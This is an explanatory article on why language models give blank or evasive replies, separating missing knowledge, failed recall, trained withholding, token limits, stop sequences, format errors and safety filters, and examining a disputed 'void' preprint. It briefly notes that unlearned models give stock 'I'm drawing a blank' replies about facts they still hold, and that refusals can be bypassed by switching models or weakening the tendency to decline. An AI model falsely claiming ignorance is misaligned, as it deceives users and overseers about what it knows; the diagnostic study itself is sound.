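# Why a Language Model Gives No Answer: Telling Missing Knowledge from Suppressed Output

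## What is an empty response, and what could cause it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it predicts a likely next piece of text, adds it, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with extra training in answering people. They usually answer, but sometimes the reply is blank, reads "I don't know", or is about something else. The user can't tell from such a reply whether the model lacks the answer or has it but didn't output it.

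Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that the two failures need different repairs. If a model never stored a fact, its developers need a larger model or more training data. If it stored the fact but cannot reach it, later training or more computation per question may be enough. Developers who have trained a model to forget dangerous or private material will also want to know whether the material is gone or the model has only stopped producing it.

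### From a question to a reply

One question in the same paper is "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The Boardwalk was in Manchester, and the answer is Oasis.

The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual way of building that vocabulary. An algorithm starts with single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text, makes that pair a new unit, and repeats. The most common words end up as single tokens, while a rare name may be split into several. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training.

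These numbers pass through a stack of layers, and the numbers that each layer computes are its activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a network of artificial neurons, which processes the information within each position. With the Oasis question, attention might carry information about "Boardwalk" and "first gig" to the last position in the prompt, and later layers might combine the two in a way that favours "Oasis". A middle layer can hold information that never appears in the output. In the paper's example, a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas produces activations that represent Texas. These help to produce the answer "Austin", although the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

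After the last layer the model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the vocabulary has only four tokens: "Oasis" with a logit of 4, "The" with 3, "I" with 2, and a special end-of-sequence token with 0. The probabilities come out at about 66, 24, 9 and 1 percent.

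Decoding is the procedure that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, here "Oasis". Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature can adjust. A low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly. Some sampling methods first discard all but a small set of likely tokens. The model adds the chosen token to the text and runs again, in this case on the question plus "Oasis".

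The loop stops at the end-of-sequence token. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, define it as a symbol that appears only at the end of a sequence, and that every finished sequence must have. In the notation of Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, the probability of a whole reply y with T tokens is

p(y) = p(EOS | y) × p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₁ … y_(T−1)),

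with every factor also depending on the prompt. For a reply of no tokens at all, only the first factor is left, the probability that the model ends at once.

Two changes to the toy example show why a blank is hard to interpret. If we add 5 to the logit of the end-of-sequence token and leave the others alone, greedy decoding returns nothing, although "Oasis" has the same logit as before and is still nearly three times as probable as "The". If we instead lower only the logit of "Oasis", from 4 to 0, as if the model had never come across the gig, the reply starts with "The" and probably goes on to name some other band. So missing knowledge does not by itself produce a blank. The lost probability goes mostly to other tokens with high logits, and something else has to give the end-of-sequence token a high logit at the start of the reply.

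### How training sets the scores

The logits depend on the model's weights, the stored numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the developers run the model over a huge collection of text and adjust the weights to raise the probability of each token that came next. Facts enter the weights as a by-product because they improve these predictions. For example, a model whose weights encode that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk can better predict the end of a sentence about the band's first gig.

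As Calderon and colleagues note, post-training then turns a program that continues documents into one that responds to questions. It also teaches the model when to decline. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes one technique for this, abstention fine-tuning, in which developers check which questions a model answers correctly, then train it to keep answering those and refuse the rest.

### Empty and evasive responses

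An empty response is a reply with no visible text. Many current models generate long hidden reasoning before they reply, so a model can produce thousands of tokens and still return an empty response. Graders usually look only at the visible text. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) uses two automated judges, one for abstention and one for correctness, and both read only the final response that follows the reasoning.

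An evasive response has text but no answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, lists five kinds of wording for it, from a plain statement that the model cannot help to a set of viewpoints with no preference among them. The survey excludes replies that ignore or reframe the question, which it classes as failures to follow instructions. The person who wanted the name of a band gets no answer either way, so "evasive" covers those replies here too. *VisionTrap* (2025), a test that uses unanswerable questions about images, makes much the same distinction as the survey, between explicit abstentions and "silent failures".

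The wording of an evasive reply does not reliably show its cause. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals by the reason given in the text: no reason, a lack of capacity, a policy, or an ethical objection. A refusal is classed as a lack of capacity if it claims one, whether or not the claim is true. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a paper on unlearning (further training meant to make a model forget specified content), lists stock replies such as "I'm drawing a blank on that one" and "That hasn't been included in my training data". A model trained to give such replies can give them about facts that its training data did contain.

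Some replies fit neither category well. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes models that return correctly formed JSON, a format for structured data, with nothing in the fields. Such a reply is not strictly empty, because it contains brackets and field names, but it is about as informative as a blank. Another unclear case is a request that a safety filter blocks before any reply appears. Li and colleagues describe this as in some ways a "maximally bare refusal", though the model may never have processed the question.

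### Five possible causes

**The model has not stored the answer.** A small model might have been trained on text that mentions Oasis often but never the Boardwalk. This is a knowledge gap, and rewording the question cannot bring out an answer the weights do not hold. The model may still guess correctly, because the question asks for a famous band and a model that places the club in Manchester has only a handful of candidates. A knowledge gap therefore predicts that the model will answer correctly no more often than it would by guessing. It only partly explains the empty response, since, as the toy example showed, post-training or something else must also have made the model likely to stop or decline when no answer scores well.

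**The model has stored the answer but does not recall it.** In the standard example, from Calderon and colleagues, a model can say where Oasis played its first gig but fails when asked who first played at the Boardwalk. To tell this kind of failure from missing knowledge, they count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in at least one context like the one it came from, such as a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the key name. They count it as known only if the model correctly answers every question about it, across different phrasings and in both directions.

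*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) argues that models store the same fact separately for different kinds of task. If so, a fact that seems to be stored but not recalled may sometimes be stored for one kind of question and missing for another. Whether an empty response reflects a recall failure or a knowledge gap would then depend on the question asked.

**Training favours withholding the answer.** In suppression, learned behaviour keeps available content out of the reply. This can happen even with harmless questions. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in many languages, notes that chat models sometimes refuse a factual question because it looks improper, for example when it concerns someone under 18. *DeclineCraft* (2026) discusses Trust-Align, which trains a model to abstain whenever the documents supplied with a question do not state the answer. If the supplied document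 is a leaflet about the Boardwalk that leaves out Oasis, a model trained this way should decline to give the name even if its weights hold it.

**A decoding setting or outside software removes the answer.** A model can use up its token budget, the maximum number of tokens a request may generate, on hidden reasoning before it writes "Oasis", or a filter can delete the name afterwards. An empty reply can also result from searching for the single most likely complete reply, which *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) examines. "Oasis", "It was Oasis" and "The band was Oasis" split the probability, and with enough such variants, each can be less likely than the empty reply, even when the empty reply is itself improbable.

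**An empty response can be the right continuation of the prompt.** Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a documentation page for developers who use Claude, describes empty responses in which the model ended its turn normally. One common cause is that a developer sends the model's finished reply back with nothing added. If the conversation already contains the question and the answer "Oasis", ending the turn immediately is a good prediction. An instruction such as "leave the line blank unless you are certain" can have the same effect. Speech models that listen and talk at the same time are routinely silent, and padding tokens fill their text stream between words. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) points out that the tendency to speak may have changed inside such a model without crossing the threshold at which speech begins, which also applies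 to text.

The expected result of changing the model's activations depends on what caused the empty response. A researcher might, for instance, weaken whatever internal pattern makes the model decline, or add a pattern that favours an answer.

| Cause | If the settings change | If the wording changes | If the activations change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stored | "Oasis" appears no more often than by guessing | No better, unless the new wording gives the answer away | With the tendency to decline weakened, the model names some band or other |
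| Stored, not recalled | More attempts or more room for reasoning sometimes produce "Oasis" | A reversed question, a first letter or the original context can bring it out | Weakening the tendency to decline tends to give a wrong band; activations from a prompt that works may give the right one |
| Withheld through training | Little change, apart from an occasional sample that slips through | A format unlike those in post-training, such as an unfinished sentence, can bring it out | Weakening the tendency to decline gives "Oasis" |
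| Removed by a setting or outside software | The answer appears once the limit or filter is gone | Little change, unless the new wording shortens the reasoning or slips past the filter | If the model reached an answer, its activations favour "Oasis" without any change |
| Silence fits the prompt | Little change, unless decoding forbids an early end | A plain new request brings the answer | Weakening the tendency to stop gives more text, though not necessarily an answer |

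The fourth cause is the easiest to test because the model and the prompt can stay the same. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) runs the same prompt twice, once with a low output limit and once with a high one.

Recall failure and trained withholding are much harder to tell apart, because rewording the question can help in both cases, either by prompting recall or by avoiding a learned refusal. To distinguish them, a researcher can keep the original wording and remove only the model's tendency to decline. The model should then answer "Oasis" if training had caused it to withhold that answer, but it is more likely to give a confident wrong answer if it was failing to recall the right one.

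The causes can also combine, for example through abstention fine-tuning. Suppose a model has stored the Oasis fact but fails to recall it on the developers' test question. The developers conclude that the model does not know the fact and train it to decline the question. The model now has a learned refusal as well as a recall problem, and a hint that would once have been enough to produce the answer may no longer work.

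### Why most of the evidence comes from wrong or refused answers

Truly empty responses are much rarer than wrong answers and refusals, so few experiments study them directly. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that a model that cannot retrieve a word usually gives a different one fluently, without pausing or hedging.

Common scoring methods also make blanks hard to see. In *The LALA Benchmark*, a test of linguistic and literary analysis, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) gave missing outputs zero in their main results, the same mark as a failed analysis. Calderon and colleagues leave out ungradable replies. They ask each question eight times and grade it as c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct replies and i the number of incorrect ones. A model that gave one correct reply and seven blanks would therefore get a perfect grade on that question.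 Unattempted replies were too rare in their data to affect the averages much, but anyone studying blanks would need the raw records. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) recommends detecting empty replies explicitly and reporting them separately from wrong ones.

Evidence from wrong answers is relevant to blanks because whether a fact is stored depends on the model's weights, not on its reply. Suppose a model answers "Happy Mondays", and a good hint then brings out "Oasis" more often than guessing could. The fact was already in the weights, and would have been there even if the first reply had been blank. When a blank occurs because the model produces an end token immediately, that token comes from the same logits, at the same position, as a wrong name or the first word of a refusal would. Researchers can read the layers that precede those logits, whichever token the model produces.

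Experiments on refusals are weaker evidence about empty responses. Lindsey and colleagues note that fine-tuning has taught Claude to begin its refusals with "I apologize", so an experiment on those refusals explains why the first token is "I". An empty response begins with the end token instead, which may have a different trigger. An intervention that stops a model from refusing could therefore have no effect on its empty responses.

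An empty reply also contains no near miss to examine, whereas a wrong answer like "Happy Mondays" at least suggests that the model had connected the question to Manchester. The prompts are also different. Researchers mostly use short factual questions, while the blanks in Anthropic's documentation occur during exchanges with software tools, where the model may have nothing to recall. The share of wrong quiz answers that come from failed recall, even if firmly established, would therefore be a poor estimate of the same share among blanks.

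## Did a setting or a filter outside the model remove the answer?

It makes sense to check the settings first because this usually takes one more request, while most methods for studying a blank need access to the model's weights, or at least many repeated questions. Checking first also helps researchers avoid mistaking a blank that arises outside the weights for missing knowledge, since such a blank carries no information about what the weights hold. Suppose a token limit stops a model just before it answers the Boardwalk question. The user sees the same blank whether the next word would have been "Oasis" or "Happy Mondays".

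Developers reach hosted models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The API returns each reply as a structured record, and a chat window usually displays only the text in it. The record holds the reply as a list of content blocks, each with a type such as text, hidden reasoning or a tool call. It also contains a stop reason, which is a code for why generation ended, and token counts, which include tokens the user never sees.

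The full record of an exchange can explain some blank answers. If a model replies only with a request to use a calculator, Anthropic gives the reply the stop reason "tool_use", and software that prints only text will show nothing, even though the exchange is unfinished. The same can happen with "pause_turn", which Claude's service returns when a run of web searches or similar steps reaches its limit, ten rounds by default. A failed request produces an error code instead of a stop reason, and a program that ignores the error may show a blank when the model never replied.

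### Token budgets spent on reasoning

Hidden reasoning counts against the token budget. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. If the model reaches the limit, the response comes back with the status "incomplete" and the reason "max_output_tokens", and this can happen before any visible text is produced. The guide recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Its sample code sets a limit of 300 and prints "Ran out of tokens during reasoning" if there is no visible text.

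Google's equivalent code is MAX_TOKENS, according to its developer reference page *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)*. A post on Google's developer forum, *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, gives an example from Gemini 2.5 Pro with a limit of 100 tokens. The text field is empty, the code is MAX_TOKENS, and the record shows 10 tokens in the prompt and 109 in total. So the model generated 99 tokens, none of them visible.

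Token counts can reveal a limit that nobody knew about. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a team moving a chat application to a newer OpenAI interface kept seeing signs of reasoning but no text, then noticed that the stalled responses were always exactly 2,048 tokens long. Replies to different prompts vary in length, so a constant count suggests a limit, in this case a default that the team had not set.

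Easy prompts can also produce empty replies. Tobias (2025), in *Ai Foundry model GPT-5-nano returns Empty response from model*, describes sending GPT-5-nano the message "hi this is a test" and getting more than 800 tokens of reasoning and an empty reply.

Token counts aren't always easy to interpret. *GPT-5 on "minimal"*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a test in which a user asked GPT-5, on its minimal reasoning setting, what a checkerboard image might be useful for, and changed only the token limit between attempts. With limits of 400 and 600, GPT-5 returned no text, and all the tokens were counted as reasoning. With a limit of 700, it returned the full answer in 508 tokens, and none were counted as reasoning.

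Those numbers are hard to reconcile. A 508-token answer with no reasoning should have fitted under a limit of 600, and at 400 it should have arrived cut short instead of vanishing. The user concluded that the service withholds unfinished answers and bills them as reasoning. Another user thought GPT-5 was reasoning even on the minimal setting. The 600-token run also sometimes succeeded, so the outcome depended partly on chance. Still, it is fairly clear that the limit caused the blank, because raising it brought the answer back.

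The status field can also be wrong. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user reports a reply that stopped short under a 200-token limit but had the status "complete", with no reason listed for the cut. Comparing the token count with the limit can therefore reveal a cut even when the status looks normal.

### Stop sequences and chat formats

A stop sequence is a string the developer chooses that ends generation when the model produces it. A developer might choose "Answer:" to keep the model from inventing a second question and answer. If the model then starts to reply "Answer: Oasis", generation ends before "Oasis". Services normally leave the stop sequence out of the returned text, so the user sees nothing.

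When a stop sequence ends a response, Anthropic's API gives the stop reason as "stop_sequence" and returns the string that caused the stop in a separate field. Google's API uses the same code, STOP, for a natural ending and for a stop sequence, so a developer using Gemini has to remove the stop sequences and run the request again to find out which one ended the response.

A wrong chat format is harder to notice. Software joins the messages of a conversation into one sequence of tokens, with special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and post-training teaches the model to continue sequences in that format. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer may leave out the marker that opens the model's turn, or use another model's markers. The model then continues a sequence unlike those in its training data, and the most likely continuation may be an immediate end-of-sequence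 token.

The stop reason doesn't help much here, because the model has ended its output in the ordinary way. To check for a formatting error, developers can convert the exact token sequence that went into the model back into text and compare it with the format the model's makers published. With hosted models, the service normally joins the messages into that format, which prevents most of these errors, but developers can still put the messages in a misleading order.

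### Turns that the model treats as finished

Anthropic's documentation describes a kind of empty reply caused by that mistake. The reply is two or three tokens long, has no content, and carries the stop reason "end_turn", which also marks a normal, complete answer. It occurs mostly after a tool returns a result.

In Anthropic's example, a user asks for the sum of 1234 and 5678, and Claude calls a calculator, which returns 6912. The developer's program sends this result back to Claude with an extra line of user text, "Here's the result". If the program does this every time in a longer conversation, user text follows each tool result, and Claude continues the pattern by ending its turn so that the user can speak next. The developer can fix this by sending the tool result alone.

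Sending the same conversation again doesn't help. Anthropic suggests adding a new user message such as "Please continue", but only as a last resort, after fixing the order of the messages.

The token count distinguishes this case, where the reply ends after two or three tokens, from an exhausted budget, where the count is at or near the limit. But "end_turn" doesn't prove that the message format was at fault, because a model that had learned in post-training to stop when it was unsure would leave the same record. If a plain question in the right format, with plenty of room for an answer, still produces two tokens and "end_turn", the cause is probably the model or the wording of the prompt rather than the settings.

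A normal stop code also doesn't always mean that the model stopped early. *Gemini 3 Pro Preview returns 0 text parts*, a user report about Google's model, describes a blank response with the code STOP and a limit of 65,536 tokens. The record lists 1,737 thinking tokens and 2,945 output tokens, but the only content block was the thinking. Neither an exhausted token budget nor an immediate stop can explain this. Because the output tokens never reached the user as text, a fault in handling the output is at least as plausible as a cause related to the model's knowledge.

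### Safety classifiers

Providers also run classifiers, separate programs that judge whether a prompt or a reply breaks the provider's rules. When a classifier stops Claude, the record lists the stop reason as "refusal" and identifies the policy category in a field called "stop_details". According to an older Anthropic page, written for the Claude 4 models, the service doesn't add a message when this happens. The user may see only part of a reply, and the developer must write any explanation that appears on the screen.

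The same page distinguishes these interruptions from refusals that the model writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text. A written refusal comes from the model's weights and may reflect its post-training, while an interruption reflects the classifier. Researchers who count both as "refused" will have trouble drawing conclusions about either one.

According to OpenAI's guide, a filtered reply is marked "incomplete", with a content filter given as the reason. Google uses several codes, including SAFETY for a possible safety violation and RECITATION for a possible copyright violation. If the developer is streaming the reply piece by piece, content blocked under SAFETY arrives empty. Google normally returns one or more "candidates", its term for possible replies. According to its Firebase documentation, a response with no candidates means something was wrong with the prompt. The developer can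 then check the "promptFeedback" field, which Google's *GenerateContentResponse* describes as the content filter results for the prompt.

A blank caused by a blocked prompt has no bearing on what the model knows. If the filter blocked the output, the model had begun to write something. A RECITATION code is also weak evidence that the model has stored the content, because text that resembles a copyrighted work closely enough to trip the filter may well have come from memory. The evidence is weak because the filter could have made a mistake, or the user might have pasted the passage into the prompt.

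Anthropic notes that a developer can usually get a response to a refused request by sending it to another Claude model. This is useful for getting an answer, but it is a weaker test of whether a filter removed the first model's answer, because switching models changes the weights along with the filter. If the second model answers "Oasis", we still don't know whether the first model could have.

Output schemas are formatting rules that force a reply into a fixed structure. According to the accepted answer to Tobias's question, an invalid schema can also suppress a response.

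### The dispute over "the void"

The 2026 preprint *Cross-Model Semantic Void Convergence Under Embodiment Prompting* argues that some blanks have a deeper cause. It reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 consistently return nothing when a prompt tells them to embody "ontologically null concepts", but respond normally to other concepts. The effect reportedly appears at different token budgets, survives some attempts to break it, and spreads to more concepts when the prompt explicitly permits silence. The preprint interprets these results as a boundary shared by two independently built systems.

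Readers who discussed the preprint online quoted some of its details. The model's instructions were to become whatever concept the user named and to "output only what the concept itself would say or express". The user's message was something like "Be the void." At temperature 0, the main results were blank in all 30 runs. GPT-5.2 also returned a blank once in 30 runs for thunder, one of the control concepts.

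One commenter tried to repeat the test through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, and got a different result. With no token limit, the prompt "Be the void." produced "∅", the symbol for the empty set, after 153 tokens of reasoning. With a limit of 100 tokens, reasoning used all 100 and the reply was blank. The commenter did not name the model, but a model that needs about 153 tokens of reasoning before it can write anything will return nothing if it has only 100.

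That shows how a limit can produce a "void", but it may not explain the preprint's blanks. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model does no reasoning by default and returns an error if a temperature is set while reasoning is on. So if the preprint's runs set the temperature to 0 and got a reply, reasoning should have been off, whereas the commenter's run used 153 reasoning tokens.

The controls also support the preprint, since a limit too low for every prompt would have left their outputs empty too. They would be weaker evidence if the model were reasoning, because it might reason for longer about how to be the void than about how to be thunder, and so reach the limit only on the void prompt.

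Setting reasoning to "off" may not always turn it off. A report on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, describes a fault in a later model. With reasoning off and no token limit, GPT-5.4 answered a question about relativity normally and used no reasoning tokens. When the user added a limit of 100 tokens, the reply was empty and the record showed 100 reasoning tokens. A second user confirmed the fault and found that the same request worked through OpenAI's newer interface. Nobody in the thread showed that GPT-5.2 had the same problem. Still, ruling out reasoning requires checking the token counts in the reply as well as the settings in the request.

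Earlier tests by the same researcher are much easier to explain by token limits. In *Textual Emergence and the Void*, Pal (2025) asked GPT-5.1 to predict how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would answer five questions, mostly about consciousness. Four of the five replies were blank. Pal calls this "representational impossibility", meaning that one model cannot represent how the other would respond. He puts the probability that the pattern arose by chance at 2.4 percent.

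But the instructions for repeating the experiment set the token limit at exactly 400 and warn that any change may affect the result. The low probability that the blanks were a coincidence is not evidence against a token limit, because a limit would produce blanks systematically. The one visible reply was 807 characters long, or about 200 tokens at roughly four characters per token, so it was short enough to fit. If the other four replies would have run longer than 400 tokens, or if the model was reasoning first, they could have disappeared in the same way as GPT-5's answer about checkerboards.

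In a later post on a discussion site, Pal (as rayanpal_) reports blank replies from several models under limits of 100 tokens for GPT models, two for Gemini and one for Claude. Gemini 3 Flash returned a blank to every prompt, including "Hello". The two-token limit is a far simpler explanation than the post's claim that such blanks are a choice of "silence over fabrication", since a reply to "Hello" requires no facts that a model could fabricate.

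None of this refutes the 2026 preprint, which claims to have varied the token budget, but the strength of that evidence depends on which budgets were tested. If a model needs 153 tokens of reasoning before it writes a symbol, the limit would cause blanks at 50, 100 and 150 tokens alike. A blank reply with a budget of several thousand tokens, a normal stop reason and no reasoning tokens would be much better evidence that the model ended the reply itself.

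If it did, silence would be a reasonable answer to the prompt. The instructions were to output only what the void would express, and a void expresses nothing. The preprint says it separates embodiment from ordinary instruction-following, but embodying the concept was the instruction. The preprint also reports that more concepts produced blank output when the prompt explicitly permitted silence. This fits the same reading, because permission makes silence a more acceptable reply. The commenter's "∅" fits too. It looks like another attempt at the same task, with a symbol instead of silence.

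The agreement between GPT-5.2 and Claude is also less surprising on this reading. Two systems trained on similar text could easily represent emptiness in the same obvious way, by returning nothing. At temperature 0, a model that is only slightly more likely to stop than to write can return a blank every time. It is still interesting that a prompt about meaning can make a model end its turn immediately without directly telling it to stay quiet. But these experiments involved no missing fact, so the blanks aren't a sign of missing knowledge. Depending on the run, they are cases of instructed silence or of an exhausted budget.

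Two small changes to the test would largely explain the blank reply. The first is to run the same prompt with the token limit raised from 100 to 25,000, recording the stop reason and the number of reasoning tokens. If text appears, the limit was responsible. If the reply is still blank, the second change is to keep the high limit and ask the same model to define the void in one sentence. A definition would show that the model could write about the concept and that the instruction to embody it had caused the blank reply.

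### Changing one setting at a time

*Silent empty generations from gpt-oss-120b, how I tracked it down* describes a developer who was getting occasional blank responses from an open OpenAI model. Lowering the reasoning effort and raising the token limit helped. The developer suspected that reasoning had been using up the token budget. That is probably right, but because both settings were changed at once, it's impossible to know whether either change alone would have been enough. Another user pointed out that the stop reason should have shown whether the limit was the cause.

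When blanks are only occasional, testing a change also takes repeated runs, because one successful retry is very little evidence that the change worked. If one in ten requests returns a blank, a change that does nothing will still be followed by 20 clean replies in a row about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

Newer models don't allow some changes. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rejects requests to turn reasoning off, so a researcher has to raise the output limit or choose a lower level of reasoning. An answer can also be missing for more than one reason. Even if a higher limit lets the model finish reasoning, a filter may still block the answer.

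The table assumes a single cause and an otherwise identical request. Its entries cover only whether text appears, not whether that text contains the right answer.

| Setting changed | Reasoning used up the budget | A stop sequence ended the reply | The format was wrong or the turn looked finished | A safety filter stepped in | The cause is in the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the token limit to 25,000 | Text appears | Still blank | Still blank, after very few tokens | Still blocked | Still blank |
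| Lower the reasoning effort | Text appears, at least more often | Usually still blank | Usually still blank | Usually still blocked | May change, because reasoning can affect recall |
| Remove the stop sequences | Still blank | Text appears | Still blank | Still blocked | Still blank |
| Correct the chat format, or send tool results alone | Usually still blank | Usually still blank | Text appears | Usually still blocked | Still blank |
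| Add a new user message, "Please continue" | Often blank again, under the same limit | Blank if the model writes the sequence again | Text usually appears | Often blocked again while the refused turn remains | Text may appear, with or without an answer |
| Send the request to another model | Text may appear if that model reasons less | Depends on how that model begins its reply | Depends on that model's format and training | Text usually appears | Any result is weak evidence about the first model |

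## What do the next-token probabilities show?

Once a researcher has ruled out token limits, filters and formatting errors, the cause of a blank reply lies in the model or the prompt. Anyone who can run the model can then read its next-token probabilities, which exist even when the reply is empty. They show how close the model came to writing something and what it would probably have written.

### How temperature changes the first choice

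The temperature setting T divides every logit before softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_T(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T).

Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that dividing the logits by the temperature T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes, and as T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. The tokens' ranking by probability stays the same at every temperature.

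Suppose that after the Boardwalk question, a model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.40, "The" 0.35 and "Oasis" 0.10, with thousands of other tokens sharing the remaining 0.15. Greedy decoding returns a blank every time, and sampling at temperature 1 returns one 40 percent of the time. Temperature 0.1 raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the tenth power. A blank is then about 3.8 times as likely as "The", because (0.40/0.35)^10 ≈ 3.8, and appears in about 79 percent of runs.

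The low temperature also hides "Oasis". At temperature 1, one reply in ten starts with the name, but at 0.1 only about one in 1.3 million does. Someone reading only the low-temperature replies would almost never see one that starts with it, although it is the third most likely first token.

*The Silence of the LLaMbs* (2026), a blog post about getting chat models to stay silent, gives a real example of how sampling and greedy decoding can differ. Google's Gemma 3 1B responded to "End this conversation immediately" with "Okay, fine." At that point the end token had a probability of 61.3 percent, so greedy decoding would have stopped. Sampling picked a line break instead, and the reply went on to offer more help.

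### Reading the first position

To explain a blank reply, a researcher looks at the probability and rank of three things at its start: the end token, the words that usually open a refusal, and the first token of the answer. All of these measurements are easy to misread.

Gemma, for instance, has two end tokens. According to the same post, the one that the software labels "end of sequence" has a logit of minus infinity at every position, and a different token, which marks the end of a turn, stops the reply. Reading the wrong token's logit would suggest that the model can never stop. The post's author also found an end probability of exactly zero for 90 percent of prompts and at first suspected a deliberate block on empty replies. The zeros came from a sampling filter that removed very unlikely tokens before the software reported their scores. The raw logit was finite, and adding 50 to it made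 the model stop at once.

The informative token sometimes comes one step later, so checking only the first position can greatly underestimate how likely a model is to say something. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) measures how likely the open model Olmo-3-7B is to begin a maths solution with "Okay". Directly after the prompt, "Okay" ranks 542nd on average, with a mean probability of 0.000013. But a paragraph break ranks second in that position, with a mean probability of 0.24, and after the break "Okay" ranks first on every problem, with a mean probability of 0.56. Multiplying these two averages gives about 0.13 for a paragraph break followed by "Okay", roughly ten thousand times the probability of "Okay" directly after the prompt.

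A line break followed by the end token also looks empty on the screen, so the end token's probability at the first position can understate how often the user sees a blank answer.

Refusals often start with the same word. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, reports that Llama 3 8B gives "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token when a request is harmful. When a request is harmless, the top token is "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26, because ordinary answers begin in many different ways.

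Checking for a single opening still misses some refusals. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) scores prompts by the probability that Llama 3.2 3B begins its reply with "I can't", adding up the versions with a straight and a curly apostrophe. About 88 percent of the refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled prompts begin with this opening. The score is only a fair detector, since a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76 percent of the time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of a list of refusals. A list catches more wordings, but if one entry is the beginning of another, the sum counts some replies twice.

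In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) use no lists. They record the log-probabilities of all possible first tokens for about 3,000 chats, then classify each chat by the three others with the most similar values. On three small open models, this method separates refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary answers with more than 99 percent accuracy.

The errors are more useful than the accuracy for explaining why a model gives no answer. Some ordinary chats had first-token probabilities close to those of the refusals, and most of these were requests with a missing part, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" without the sentence. A request for a cake recipe also moved toward the refusals when a system prompt forbade the model to give one. So the first-token probabilities can show that a model is about to decline, but they look much the same whether the cause is a safety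 rule, a missing input or an arbitrary instruction.

A likely refusal opening doesn't guarantee a refusal either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B tends to open its knowledge refusals with "As". When the model was forced to start with "As" on questions it would otherwise get wrong, it refused only about a third of the time and went back to answering the question in the other cases.

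### Scoring an answer that the model did not give

To score a whole reply, researchers usually add the logarithms of its token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, since products of many small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store:

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(y_j | x, y₁ … y_(j−1)),

where x is the prompt and y_j is the j-th token of the reply. This formula works for any text, including text the model did not produce. A researcher can put "Oasis" after the Boardwalk question, run the model once, and read the probability of each token in the name. Even a blank reply can therefore be followed by a test of the answer.

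The score means little without something to compare it with. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses passages with two possible locations for an object, such as a box and a basket. For each of 192 passages and 41 open models, it subtracts the log-probability of one location from that of the other. If the same subtraction were applied to "Oasis" with a probability of 1 percent and "Blur" with 0.1 percent, the difference would be log 0.01 − log 0.001 ≈ 2.3, meaning that "Oasis" is ten times as likely as "Blur".

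That could still reflect fame, since Oasis may be ten times as likely as Blur after any question about a British band. The same comparison is therefore needed for a club where neither band started. If the ratio is ten to one there too, naming the Boardwalk did not make Oasis more likely relative to Blur.

Comparing names or sentences of different lengths causes another problem, because each extra token lowers the total score. This puts "Happy Mondays" at a disadvantage against a shorter name. Dividing by the number of tokens overcorrects in longer texts, favouring long answers even when they are no better. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) finds that later tokens in a reply get higher probabilities, with the average log-probability rising by about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. It is safer to compare answers of similar length in the same sentence,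 for example after "The band was".

A model's next-token scores may not match what it writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares chat models' first-token scores on multiple-choice questions with their written answers and finds that the two match poorly, especially when the topic makes refusal likely. For example, a model can give C the highest score among the answer options and still begin its reply with "I".

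The probability a model assigns to its own reply is also a poor guide to whether the reply is true. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The typical probability per token was about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in incorrect ones, and the two groups overlapped too much for the score to separate them well. Predictable wording alone can produce a high score, as it did in refusals such as "I don't have information about that."

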